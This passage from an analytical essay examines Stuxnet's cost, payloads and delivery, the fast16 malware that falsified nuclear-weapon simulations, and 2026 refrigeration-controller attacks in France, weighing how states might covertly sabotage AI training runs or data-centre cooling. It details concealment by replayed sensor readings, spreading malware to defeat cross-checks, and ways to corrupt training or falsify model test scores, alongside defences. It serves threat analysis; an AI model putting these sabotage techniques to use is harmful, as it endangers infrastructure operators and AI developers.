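Published estimates of what Stuxnet cost differ by a factor of a thousand or more. The lowest is based on a guess by Falliere and colleagues that the work took perhaps six months and five to ten core developers, not counting testers and managers. That is two and a half to five person-years, or at most $1 million if a developer cost $200,000 a year. The guess was speculative, like the rest of their reconstruction, and they made it before anyone had recognised the 2007 version. The project lasted more than four years, so six months could cover at most the work on one version.

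The most careful estimate of the costs is in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, by Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University. The attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions on defence, according to *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (Slayton, 2017), which replies to a critic of the article. Both sides spent most of the money on skilled people. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) identifies intelligence as the attackers' main expense. Engineers pass on much of what they know about running a plant without writing it down, so an attacker can't copy it from a computer and may need spies on the ground.

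Slayton describes the figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, made partly to show how uncertain such estimates are. They are uncertain in part because successful intruders rarely reveal their false starts, which are part of the cost. The failed trials in Britain are an example of spending that would normally stay hidden.

The highest figure, $1 billion to $2 billion, comes from an investigation that the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* published in January 2024. According to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*, Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA when the operation began, reportedly told one of the newspaper's sources that Stuxnet had cost that much to develop. The claim is second-hand and has no breakdown. Two experienced malware researchers, Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen, doubted the figure. The security writer Graham Cluley also found it hard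 to take seriously without an explanation of how it was calculated (Cluley, in *Stuxnet*).

Much of the disagreement is probably about what to count. A reader's comment under Cluley's article says that Raiu put the cost of creating the malware at $20 million and that of the whole operation at $1 billion. A comment is weak evidence of what Raiu thinks, but the distinction is sensible. A still wider count would include all of Nitro Zeus, which the documentary *Zero Days* described as a plan to bring Iran to a halt, with Stuxnet only a small part of it. *Mutually assured cyber destruction?* in The Times of Israel reports that the film's sources put the cost of those preparations at "hundreds of millions, maybe billions". Someone who half remembered that figure might easily attach it to Stuxnet alone.

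The test beds raise the same problem, because counting only the extra spending would make the rehearsal look cheap. Libya's centrifuges cost the United States almost nothing, and Israel had already spent years learning to run its own for other reasons. A country starting from nothing would have to spend much more, and Langner thought criminals and terrorists could not have managed it at all. Slayton's range is the most useful estimate because it rests on a published analysis, though the true figure could still lie well outside it.

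Slayton also argues that attackers and defenders each weigh the benefit of their efforts minus the cost, not the cost alone. Slayton estimated that the United States and Iran each valued the nuclear programme at about $10 billion a year, based on the revenue each had been willing to lose over it. An operation that cost $500 million would be 5 percent of one year's value, so neither side had much reason to economise.

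### The case that an AI rehearsal would be easier

To practise on AI hardware, a government could rent chips by the hour and install much of the open software its rival uses, without waiting for another country to surrender equipment. It could also call on engineers from its own AI companies, much as Israel reportedly called on retired staff from Dimona.

Software is also easier to test than centrifuges. Every copy of a program is identical, whereas centrifuges can be hard to get running at all, and the British couldn't get their P-1s to spin. A trial that corrupts a calculation doesn't have to break anything, so the same team could repeat it many times. AI developers test ideas on small models before a large training run, which suggests that people can learn a good deal about big systems from small tests.

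Small tests would be cheap by the standards of Stuxnet, and money would limit a rehearsal only near full scale. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, a round number chosen for illustration, a thousand chips would cost about $1.4 million for a month. A hundred thousand would cost $144 million, close to the bottom of Slayton's range for the whole Natanz operation, and a million would cost $1.4 billion.

An attack on the building would be even easier to rehearse, because its cooling and power equipment is largely standard. Saboteurs who didn't mind being discovered wouldn't need to reproduce the training run.

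### What a rented cluster would leave out

Natanz repeated the same cascade many times, so an attacker who had one working cascade could learn how most of the others would behave. A training run has no comparable unit to test on, because all its chips work on one calculation and some problems appear only when very large numbers of them have to stay synchronized.

A small rehearsal can miss rare faults that would show up on a large cluster. Suppose the attacker's code has a side effect that crashes the system once in every 100,000 days of chip time. In a rehearsal with 1,000 chips, the crash would happen about once in 100 days, and the testers might never see it. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, it would happen about once a day, and the victim's engineers would start looking for the cause. Clusters also crash for ordinary reasons, which might hide the problem for a while, but the attacker would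 not have planned for it.

A full-scale rehearsal would be difficult even for a rich government. The largest clusters are in demand for training, so a state in an AI race would have to delay its own work to rehearse. Some states might not have a big enough site. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, for example, is far too small to stand in for Colossus 2. A rehearsal would also be hard to keep secret. The Americans reportedly hid the purpose of the centrifuge tests by dividing them among laboratories, but a test that needs all the chips together can't be divided.

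The rival's training code and monitoring system are harder to obtain than the chips, because an attacker would have to steal them, and steal them again as they changed. Without them, a rehearsal could show that an attack can spoil some training run, but not that it would spoil the rival's without being noticed.

People are also part of the monitoring, and none of the reported centrifuge tests could show how Iran's engineers would react. The attackers apparently learned that from intercepts after the attacks had begun. Former employees of an AI company could play the defenders in an exercise, but they would know from the start that something was wrong. Slayton asked an organiser of the National Security Agency's annual cyber defence exercise for data on how many attempts a break-in takes. The organiser replied that nobody collected it and that the exercises were too artificial to be a good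 source.

The parts of a GPU cluster are thus easier to copy than those of Natanz, but the whole system is harder to copy. That favours attacks on standard equipment, where a partial copy may be good enough. Covert sabotage of a leading training run would most need rehearsal against the developer's monitoring and its engineers' judgement, which a government can't rent. A state that valued the outcome as highly as Slayton thinks the United States valued stopping Iran would probably pay for whatever rehearsal it could get and accept the remaining risk. Its first full test would then take place on the rival's own system, where a mistake could reveal the operation.

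## How closely the code was fitted to one plant

Stuxnet's makers needed realistic rehearsals partly because they had written their code for a single plant. The malware had two payloads, the parts that do the harm, and each attacked different equipment. The first tampered with gas pressure and the second with rotor speed. Langner judged the pressure attack to be about ten times as complex as the speed attack, and it depended much more on the details of Natanz.

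### The pressure attack

The first payload used Iran's own safety equipment to attack the centrifuges. Three fast-acting valves connected each centrifuge to the pipes of its stage. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, the valves closed and cut it off, so engineers could replace it while the rest of the cascade kept running. If several centrifuges in one stage were cut off, gas pressure rose in the others, and an exhaust valve released the excess. Langner thinks Iran could not have kept enriching uranium without this arrangement, because its centrifuges broke so often. For comparison, he shows an original European cascade of the same basic design, which has no valves.

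Once on the controller that ran these valves, the payload placed itself between the controller's normal program and the plant's sensors and valves. Most of the time it passed signals through unchanged. It waited for a particular combination of plant conditions, which might occur only rarely, and recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings. During the attack it replayed them in a loop. The normal program kept running, but it received false readings, and its commands no longer had any effect. Operators would have seen normal readings on their screens, and automatic alarms that relied on the same readings would have stayed silent.

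Meanwhile the payload closed the valves on every centrifuge in the first two and last two stages, which blocked both exits from the cascade. It also cut off some centrifuges in the other stages, but none in the stage where fresh gas entered. Gas kept flowing in and could not get out, so the pressure rose in the centrifuges that were still connected. The exhaust valves should then have opened. Langner believes the malware kept them shut by misleading the smaller controllers that operated them, though he is less certain of this step.

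### The speed attack

The 2009 payload attacked the motors instead. Each centrifuge had its own motor, and a smaller Siemens controller managed all 164 in a cascade. The malware interfered about once a month, alternating between two routines. The first raised the motors' target speed from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes, including acceleration time. The stress in a spinning rotor's wall rises with the square of its speed, so reaching the higher speed would have put a rotor under about 80 percent more stress than usual.

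About a month later, the second routine slowed the rotors to 120 revolutions a minute, almost a standstill, and then brought them back to normal speed, all within 50 minutes. An IR-1 rotor vibrates strongly at certain speeds below its normal one, and it can break whenever it passes through one of them. The routine took every rotor through all of those speeds twice.

The speed attack suspended the controller's normal program, so the speeds stored in the controller's memory stopped updating. Any screen that showed them would have gone on displaying the last normal figures. Since the rotors normally run at a constant speed, nobody would have found an unchanging number odd. As Langner points out, many accounts wrongly say that this attack also replayed recorded readings to the operators.

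But this disguise was cruder. An experienced engineer who examined the controller would eventually have noticed that its program stopped for up to an hour at a time. Langner adds that staff in the cascade hall could have heard the rotors slowing down if they had taken off their ear protection.

### How the code recognised Natanz

Stuxnet infected many computers that had nothing to do with uranium, so it had to check that it had reached the right plant. It looked for a Windows computer with the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers, and then for the right model of controller. It then compared the equipment with the description of Natanz in its code, which covered the valves and stages for the pressure attack and the frequency converters for the speed attack. If anything important was missing, the payload did nothing. These checks are probably why Stuxnet caused no reported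 physical damage outside Natanz.

The attackers had to get these checks right before they released the code, because they could not call off an attack once it reached a controller. According to Langner, the malware had no way to remove its code from an infected controller. In August 2010 Iran blocked the connections the attackers had used to monitor and update the malware on ordinary computers, and from then on Stuxnet ran on its own.

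The pressure attack depended on the plant's layout. If the number of stages had changed, the valves listed in the code would no longer have matched the two ends of the cascade. Langner thinks the attack would then have done nothing at best, and at worst would have crashed the controller's program and alerted the engineers. He thinks the attackers must have known that Iran might change the layout, as it later did. They could expect some warning, since in his view international inspectors would have noticed the work on the pipes in ample time.

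The speed attack was less closely fitted to the plant. Each rotor had its own motor wherever it stood in the cascade, so the payload depended little on how the stages were arranged. A new cascade layout would probably not have stopped it, but a new supplier of frequency converters might have. This simpler payload was therefore probably the more robust of the two, though it was also easier to detect.

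### Standard parts and private code

Most of the electronics at Natanz were ordinary commercial products, but Iran had put them together in an unusual way. The Siemens controllers had been on the market since 1999 and communicated with the plant's equipment through a common European standard. Langner found no sign of a commercial product on the control-room screens, and he thought the software looked like the work of people with little experience. A programmer who knew Siemens controllers well could have learned to take one over, but would not have known from that alone which valves to close.

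AI clusters also combine standard products with private work. Nvidia makes most of the chips outside China, and Google, Amazon and Huawei make most of the rest. Many developers use shared frameworks such as PyTorch, and the leading developers add their own private code. A flaw in a widely used framework might let an attacker into several companies, but the attacker would still need to know how to spoil a particular model without anyone noticing.

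Leading developers also change their private code in some way nearly every week. Suppose that each week there is a 5 percent chance of a change that disables an attack. The attack would then have only about an even chance of still working after 13 weeks, which is roughly the length of a training run. The 5 percent is only for illustration, and the true figure might be lower during an important run, because engineers are reluctant to alter software that is working. An attacker might then get a few weeks of stable code, compared with the years of stability the attackers had at Natanz.

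An attacker might prefer to target the standard layers because they change more slowly. A chip's circuits, for example, stay the same for as long as it is in use. The malware fast16, which tampered with calculations rather than machinery, is a partial precedent. But an attack on a shared layer would need something like Stuxnet's target checks, or it would also damage the work of universities, hospitals and the attacker's own companies. Writing those checks would require knowing what distinguishes the rival's training run from everyone else's, so much of the work of fitting the code to its target would remain.

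### More targets, more witnesses

Uniformity helps an attacker who wants to hit many sites at once, but it is less useful to one who wants to stay hidden, because each additional infected site is another place where somebody might notice the attack. If each site independently had a 1 percent chance of discovering an attack in any given month, a single site would have about an 11 percent chance of discovering it within a year. With 50 sites, at least one would almost certainly discover it in that time and could warn the others.

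Stuxnet's own history fits this pattern. The first version spread very little, and the antivirus industry recognised it as malware only about six years after someone submitted a copy. The later version spread widely, and VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian company with no connection to Natanz, came across it about a year after its release and exposed the operation. The wider spread may not fully explain the faster discovery, because the later version also used conspicuous techniques for breaking into Windows.

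A discovery protects everyone only if somebody produces a fix and everyone installs it. Falliere and colleagues' timeline shows how much the wait for a fix can vary. Microsoft fixed the Windows flaw that let Stuxnet spread from USB sticks within seven weeks of VirusBlokAda's report. A security magazine described another flaw that Stuxnet used, in Windows' printing software, in April 2009, but Microsoft did not fix it until September 2010, 17 months later.

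Industrial suppliers were slower. Langner writes that Siemens at first disputed that its engineering software had any vulnerabilities, and took two years to fix one that Stuxnet had used. In late 2013 several others still had no fix, including the one that allowed false sensor readings.

AI developers should do better than this, at least with their software. They employ many capable programmers, who can repair an open-source framework without waiting for a supplier. An update may mean pausing a run, but that harms them far less than leaving a known vulnerability unpatched.

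Uniformity also creates a problem for the attacker's own country. American and Chinese developers use some of the same frameworks and chips. An intelligence service that found a serious flaw in one of these could keep it secret for use against a rival, but that would leave its own country's developers exposed to anyone else who found it. The United States and Israel risked much less by keeping the peculiarities of Natanz secret.

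### The refrigeration attacks of October 2026

A recent attack in France shows what saboteurs can do to standard equipment when they don't mind being noticed. On the night of 11 October 2026, they changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at about 700 supermarkets and other large food stores. The main official account, the Centre de Coordination des Crises Cyber's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), reports large losses of food and at least 15 fires, and blames Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The centre brings together France's cybersecurity agency, military cyber command and intelligence services. *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators found Farsi text and tools linked to the unit, and that Iran had not yet responded publicly.

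The hackers who attacked Europe's fridge systems did not need anything like the knowledge of Natanz that Stuxnet required, because they could do harm with the defrost function, which warms the equipment and which every shop already had. Their preparation also seems to have been short. Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) puts the reconnaissance only weeks before the damage, whereas Stuxnet's took years. The hackers may not have needed advanced tools either. Sabin (2026), in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare*, found no clear evidence that they had used AI, and quotes a security adviser who thought nobody had looked at such systems until they made the news.

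Even concealment may be getting easier. According to Martin (2026) in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*, researchers at the security company Claroty had already shown that someone who took over one of these controllers could switch off the cooling while staff still saw normal temperatures. The pressure attack used false readings in much the same way. There is no sign that the October attackers faked readings, and warm food would soon have exposed the deception.

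The attack reached many supermarkets but did limited damage. ABC News' *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets* (2026) reports the French finance minister's statement that the attack affected about 7 percent of the country's 10,000 supermarkets and did not threaten its food supply. At one chain, Coopérative U, it affected 80 of 2,000 stores, most of which kept their refrigeration running.

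The attack also tests the idea that one fix protects everyone. Danfoss, the Danish company that made much of the equipment, had fixed three flaws in a newer model in March and August 2025, more than a year before the attack. Poireault (2026) reports in *France*, an Infosecurity Magazine article, that 74 percent of the French control panels visible on the internet were still running versions without all the fixes on the day of the attack. Danfoss said most of the affected controllers were either older models that no longer received security updates or newer ones with outdated software. It has not confirmed how the attackers got in, so the fixes might not have stopped them.

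Disconnection did spread quickly. On 12 October, CERT-FR's *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026), an alert from the French government's computer emergency team, told owners to disconnect the controllers or restrict access to them. By 14 October, the number of French panels visible online had fallen from 1,825 to 537. Poireault cites researchers who concluded that owners were unplugging the panels instead of updating them, because patched and unpatched ones were disappearing at about the same rate. The researchers thought unplugging was probably the best choice. *Don't bother patching*, by the Dutch security company Midnight Blue, also recommends reducing exposure first, and describes how the company's researchers found several new flaws in the newer Danfoss model in less than an hour.

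The attacks continued after they were publicized. A second wave in early November hit businesses in at least 11 European countries, including British meat suppliers and three sites of France's national blood service. *Over 100 European Stores Hit as Supermarket Fridge Attacks Return* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it involved equipment from a second maker, Copeland, as well as Danfoss. The French report doesn't identify who was responsible. Langner had predicted in 2013 that an open attack on industrial equipment would not rule out another, because owners might take well over a year to protect themselves. The second wave came within about three weeks.

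### What this implies for data centre cooling and power

The cooling and power equipment in a data centre has more in common with a supermarket's refrigerators than with the cascades at Natanz. A few large suppliers make most of it, many sites use similar products, and a saboteur can predict what will happen if the cooling stops. Security may also be weak. The Russian news report *Не нужно ломать сервер — хватит системы охлаждения. Найдено слабое место дата-центров* (Antipov, 2026) says that almost 90 percent of data centres' building-management systems communicate without encryption or any check on who is sending a command. The figure apparently comes from Claroty, which sells protection for such systems, and it doesn't show how many of them an outsider could reach. Old equipment that accepts commands without checking the sender is much less dangerous on a closed network.

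The French attackers didn't need to reach any particular shop. If one had a firewall, they could attack another, and 700 successes out of 10,000 made headlines around the world. A state that wanted to stop one training run would have to get into one building, or a handful of them, and overheating a data centre somewhere else wouldn't make up for failing there. Standard equipment would still save it much of the research, but it would have to get past that site's own defences, which are likely to be much better than those of the French shops.

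The effects would differ too. AI chips slow down or shut down when they overheat, so a cooling failure would normally stop the computation before it destroyed the chips. The cooling equipment could be more vulnerable. NPR's *A new cold war* (2026) describes an attack on an Israeli food plant that broke the compressors in its industrial freezers. The plant stood idle for over a week while engineers waited for parts from abroad. Cyber Isnaad Front, which French officials say is one of the names Shahid Kaveh uses, claimed the attack. A large data centre should have spare cooling units and maintenance contracts that a food plant lacks, but it might struggle to replace many large machines at once.

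The French case offers less evidence about power. The same attackers also targeted Schneider Electric equipment at several small hydroelectric plants, and officials described the effects as moderate. Schneider is a major supplier of power equipment to data centres, but data centres don't necessarily use the same products or have the same weaknesses. Large data centres also have backup batteries and generators.

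All of this would be overt sabotage, since the victim would notice a hall full of overheating computers, but the victim might still not know whom to blame. France took four weeks to accuse Iran publicly, and a former FBI official told Axios after the November wave that Russia was a reasonable first suspect. An attacker could therefore get some of the benefits of anonymity without having to make the damage look accidental.

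A developer could probably protect itself against attacks of this kind without falling seriously behind, though MAIM's supporters argue otherwise. French shopkeepers took most of their exposed panels off the internet in three days. A data centre operator could do the same before anyone attacked, without delaying a training run. Disconnection would rule out the quick, remote kind of attack that succeeded in France, but it would not stop an attacker who had someone carry the code inside, as happened at Natanz.

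## The fast16 malware and the sabotage of calculations

The malware fast16 left computers running but changed the results of their calculations, whereas an attack on a data centre's cooling stops the computers. This makes fast16 the closest known precedent for covertly spoiling a training run. Its programmers finished the only known copy in summer 2005, but nobody publicly explained what it did until April and May 2026.

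### A name on a leaked list

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the NSA. One of them included a list of drivers, low-level programs that Windows loads when it starts. NSA hackers could use the list to see which drivers on a target's computer might belong to another government's malware, and whether to withdraw or treat them as friendly. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) reports that the note beside the name fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on", which suggests that the NSA or an ally had made the malware.

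According to Kim Zetter's account in Zero Day, someone uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, in October 2017, and it went unnoticed for two years. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne, an American security company, found it in 2019 while looking for early malware built around Lua, a small scripting language that Flame's programmers also used. The file looked like an ordinary Windows utility, but it contained the name from the NSA's list. He and Vitaly Kamluk, an independent researcher, worked out its purpose after years of trying, with the help of AI. When they published their findings in April 2026, only one of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flagged the file as malicious, and with limited confidence.

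### What it did to a simulation

SentinelOne found that fast16 changed the arithmetic in certain programs as the computer loaded them. To identify those programs, SentinelOne compared the malware's 101 matching rules with a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more rules, and they were tools for precise calculation in fields like physics and civil engineering. The best candidates were LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese program for modelling water. SentinelOne could not say what the altered numbers represented.

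A few weeks later, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed that the malware targeted LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN. Engineers use both for ordinary work such as testing car designs, but the malware acted only on simulations of high explosives, and only once the density of the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium's normal density is about 19. According to Symantec, uranium can pass 30 only inside an implosion weapon, in which explosives squeeze a uranium core until it becomes supercritical and a chain reaction can grow.

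Above that density, fast16 reduced the pressure the program calculated. In LS-DYNA, the reduction grew gradually with density, presumably because a sudden drop would have looked suspicious.

Symantec researchers Vikram Thakur and Eric Chien told Zero Day that the engineers would have seen too little pressure for supercriticality, so a sound design would have looked like a failure. Stuxnet's false readings had the opposite effect, making failing centrifuges look healthy. The physicist David Albright thinks the engineers might have added explosives or reworked their mathematics to fix a problem that did not exist. He highly doubts that the false numbers ever reached real equipment.

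Symantec is more cautious in its written report and leaves open whether the users saw false failures, false successes or strange results. When its researchers ran a tampered simulation up to a density of 33, the material compressed more than it should have, which could make a design look better than it was. By Symantec's account, the calculated pressure would have been about 10 percent too low at that density. That is more than the 1 to 5 percent reduction that Albright thinks engineers would probably not have noticed, so an expert might have found the results for a strongly compressed design odd.

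People who know the code well think fast16 made good designs look bad, which is plausible, but they have not demonstrated it. In Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, written before Symantec published, an independent analyst guessed instead that the malware made materials look stronger than they were, so that real parts would fail early.

### Why it spread to every machine on the network

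An engineer who doubts a result can run the same simulation on another computer. SentinelOne points out that this check would have exposed fast16 if the second computer had been clean. The malware therefore copied itself to other machines on the same network, where the simulation would give the same wrong answer. Matching results would have made the engineers more confident in that answer. Thakur told Zero Day that people in 2005 still considered computers mostly trustworthy.

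Symantec found that the programmers had also designed fast16 not to spread beyond the target's network. Outside security companies therefore had little chance of coming across it, unlike the later versions of Stuxnet.

The engineers could have detected the false results by repeating a calculation on an unaffected computer. Fast16 looked for 18 security products and normally would not install itself on a computer that had one, so a single well-protected machine could have given the right answer, as could a computer on a separate network. A physical test would have been the best check, but Albright believes that Iran's weapons research after 2003 continued on a much smaller scale and relied on simulations alone. If so, the engineers had no experiment to compare with the computer's results.

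### Before Stuxnet or alongside it

SentinelOne claims that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, counting back from 2010, when the public learned of Stuxnet. The Chinese security company Antiy objects in *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It agrees that fast16 came first but thinks the gap was much shorter, because the attackers had put Stuxnet into Natanz by 2007 and begun preparing it in 2005. Zetter goes further in Zero Day and treats the two as parts of one campaign from the same period.

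The main file of fast16 has a timestamp of 30 August 2005, only nine weeks before someone registered the internet addresses of Stuxnet's servers, so Zetter is right that the two projects overlapped. But fast16 may already have been in use for some time. That copy contained separate instructions for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and Symantec suspects that the programmers added these over several years as their victims changed versions. If so, fast16 was sabotaging simulations well before Stuxnet reached a centrifuge, though nobody has found an earlier copy to confirm this.

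### Which programs it attacked

Antiy wrote its analysis before Symantec's report appeared and treated all three of SentinelOne's candidates as real targets. It warned that bridges and dams might collapse years after someone falsified the engineers' calculations. Antiy is a Chinese company and had reason to worry, since PKPM is very widely used in China. But SentinelOne had found only partial matches with PKPM and MOHID, and Symantec notes that some of the patterns in fast16 could fit several simulation programs.

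The density threshold of 30 grams per cubic centimetre also counts strongly against Antiy's interpretation. Osmium, the densest natural element, has a density of about 22.6, and nothing in a bridge or dam comes close to 30. Antiy also thought that fast16 changed only the fifth or sixth significant digit of a result, whereas Symantec found much larger changes. LS-DYNA and AUTODYN are now well established as targets. Symantec's researchers told Zero Day that there may be a third target, which they could not identify.

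### How firmly the evidence points to Iran

Zetter writes that nuclear experts are certain the target was Iran, but Albright, the expert she quotes, says he can't exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. He still thinks the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium all point to Iran. North Korea's weapons programme relied mainly on plutonium at the time, which supports his view. Symantec's report does not name a country.

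American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, which would have left fast16 with little to sabotage in 2005. Israeli and German agencies believed the work had resumed by then. Albright thinks the work shrank to computer simulations, which would fit the malware well, but he is partly inferring this from the same gap in the record that fast16 seems to fill.

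Albright told Zero Day that academic publications show that both simulation programs were in use in Iran at the relevant time. SentinelOne also mentions reports that Iran may have broken the 2015 nuclear deal, which banned computer models of nuclear explosive devices. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) describes many recent Iranian studies that appear to disregard the ban. These reports and studies are weaker evidence, since they show little about what Iranian engineers were doing ten or more years earlier. Iran is by far the most likely target, but no one has publicly reported an infected Iranian computer.

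The attribution of fast16 to the United States and its allies also rests mainly on inference. The NSA's list shows that the agency knew of the malware and was not worried by it, but not which country wrote it. No government has claimed responsibility.

Antiy accepts that the malware came from the American side but calls the disclosure "psychological warfare". It argues that SentinelOne chose to publish in April 2026, when talks with Iran were close to collapse, to frighten America's opponents with an old and secret capability. Antiy's evidence is the timing and SentinelOne's close ties to the US government, which raise the question of motive but don't settle it. Antiy also praises the quality of the technical work. Whatever SentinelOne's motives were, Symantec has since confirmed the main finding.

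### An unknown effect

Someone probably used fast16, since the NSA would have had little reason to tell its hackers about malware that nobody had deployed. But nobody knows how often it altered a simulation, what the engineers did next, or how much damage it did. No victim has described it, and Zero Day reports that it is unclear whether the victims ever found the code.

Symantec found one small clue about fast16's effects. At least once, the malware's programmers seem to have added support for an older version of the targeted software after a newer one. The engineers may have noticed odd results, blamed the new version and gone back to the old one, leading the attackers to add support for it. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal. If this explanation is right, fast16 caused some confusion, but its victims also knew something was wrong.

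Even Iran's own records might not settle the question. According to documents that Israel obtained in 2018, the weapons programme was already struggling before 2003 because of design problems and a lack of scientific knowledge. Albright thinks these problems probably continued while fast16 was active. A failed simulation in 2005 could have resulted from sabotage or a bad design, and inspectors could not count such failures as they counted centrifuges at Natanz.

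### Fast16 as a precedent for AI

SentinelOne calls fast16 a "harbinger" of attacks on extremely expensive computing work of national importance, such as advanced physics, cryptography and nuclear research. SentinelOne doesn't mention AI, but a leading training run would fit the description.

Fast16 resembles an attack on AI compute more closely than Stuxnet does. It interfered with only one kind of calculation in commercial software that many organisations used, without breaking machines or stealing anything. An attack on a shared AI framework would need similar precision. Fast16 also stayed out of public view for more than twenty years, which is good evidence that a state can build such malware and keep it secret.

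The fast16 case is much weaker evidence that the work would be easy. Thakur told Zetter that the expertise and human effort behind fast16 were "massive". The attackers had to understand two complicated programs and the physics of an imploding uranium core. The Reversemode analysis concludes that such an operation is almost impossible without knowing nearly every internal detail of the target. The attackers at least had a fixed physical threshold, the density at which a simulation became interesting, whereas a training run offers no equally clear sign of when to interfere or by how much.

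Fast16 also needed repeated updates. There were ten versions over several years, or one every few months, and the attackers may have needed new intelligence each time the engineers switched software. The leading AI developers change their private code far more often.

Another difference is that a trained model can be tested directly, whereas Iran's engineers had no bomb to test. How much this helps an AI developer depends on what the attacker corrupts. The nearest equivalent to fast16 would be malware that falsified a model's test scores so that a good model appeared to perform poorly. The developer could expose this by copying the model to an isolated computer with freshly installed software and rerunning the tests. That would take far less computing than training, although strict rules about moving the weights might slow the process.

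Malware that corrupted the training itself would be harder to deal with. The finished model really would be worse, so testing it on a clean computer would again produce bad scores but wouldn't show why. The developer might still blame its data or methods. Direct testing would keep the developer from throwing away a good model, but it would not recover the months lost on a bad one.

A second computer could also help here if the developer used it earlier. Repeating a whole training run would cost too much, but engineers could load a checkpoint onto separate machines, repeat a few steps and compare the results. They would have to allow for small differences in rounding and for faulty chips, which can also give wrong answers without warning. Training on two makes of chip would provide a more independent check, because the attacker would need to corrupt both in the same way. That would be difficult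 but may be possible, since the makers of fast16 wrote code for two different simulation programs.

Two experienced analysts tried for years to decipher fast16 and succeeded only after they turned to AI. This is mildly encouraging for defenders, because the companies most likely to face this kind of sabotage have the best AI systems. But AI can only examine a suspicious file once someone has noticed it, and fast16 sat on a public website for two years before anyone noticed it.

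## How the malware was carried into the plant

Nobody has explained publicly how fast16 first reached its victims' computers. Journalists and security companies have found out much more about Stuxnet, which was hard to deliver because the control systems at Natanz had no connection to the internet.

Engineers call this separation an air gap. It keeps outsiders from connecting to a plant, but people and equipment still have to cross it. Somebody has to install, program and repair the controllers, often with a laptop also used at other sites. The attackers seem to have relied at first on an agent who could go inside. From June 2009 they instead infected Iranian companies and let the malware travel on other people's computers.

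### The agent recruited by Dutch intelligence

The first version of Stuxnet could hardly spread on its own. According to Langner, someone had to install it on an engineer's computer or pass the engineer an infected file, perhaps on a USB stick.

In 2019 Zetter and Modderkolk reported that this person was an Iranian engineer working for the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service. He got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic for a front company, collected information that helped the Americans and Israelis develop the code, and later delivered the malware. According to SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet*, he either put it into the plant's systems himself from a USB stick or infected the computer of another engineer, who then carried it in. The Times of Israel attributes the story to four intelligence sources. One of them called him "the most important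 way of getting the virus into Natanz", so there may have been other routes.

In January 2024 Modderkolk published a different account in *de Volkskrant*, identifying the agent as Erik van Sabben, a Dutchman whom the AIVD had recruited in 2005. SecurityWeek reports that he was 36, had a technical background and worked for a heavy transport company in Dubai. He also did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife, so he had ordinary reasons to travel there. One source said the malware was on a water pump he installed at Natanz. Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* notes that the 2019 reporters had believed the agent was Iranian.

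The 2024 account has more sources. Iran Daily's *Americans played Dutch over Stuxnet* says Modderkolk spoke to dozens of people, including 19 employees of the AIVD and its military counterpart. The weakest part of the account is the claim that a pump carried the malware. Langner told SecurityWeek that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet", and the malware needed a Windows computer to run. If van Sabben did install a pump, he may have brought the malware in on something else, such as a laptop. Hayden, the former CIA director, would not confirm the story because the details are still classified. Wouter Scherpenisse, a doctoral researcher in Rotterdam whom IO+ interviewed, thinks the first version needed physical access but leaves open whether it came on a USB stick or a pump.

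The summaries of the 2024 article also disagree about dates. *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran* (Aksunger, 2024) puts the installation in 2007, and Iran Daily puts it in 2008. Van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident in the United Arab Emirates, which SecurityWeek places two weeks after the sabotage and the Dutch magazine Computable places two years after it. This may reflect the same disagreement about the installation date, since a death around the start of 2009 would roughly fit both accounts if SecurityWeek counts from late 2008 and Computable from 2007. Someone submitted a copy of Stuxnet to a scanning service in November 2007, which makes the earlier date a little more likely.

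A story published before the public had heard of Stuxnet supports the Dutch connection. In September 2008 the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) quoted a Dutch press report that the AIVD had run a top-secret operation to infiltrate and sabotage Iran's weapons industry. The Dutch had reportedly sabotaged several deliveries, shared what they learned with the CIA, and just recalled an agent because the United States was supposedly about to attack Iran with unmanned aircraft. No such attack came, so the newspaper's sources were wrong about at least one important point.

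The Dutch government has neither confirmed nor denied any of this. In written answers to the lower house of parliament, published as Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Karabulut (SP) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2019), the foreign minister refused to discuss the alleged involvement. But he disclosed that the AIVD had checked Modderkolk's book before publication for state secrets and for anything that might endanger people. The interior minister also refused to discuss the allegation in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Sneller (D66) aan de Minister-President* (2024).

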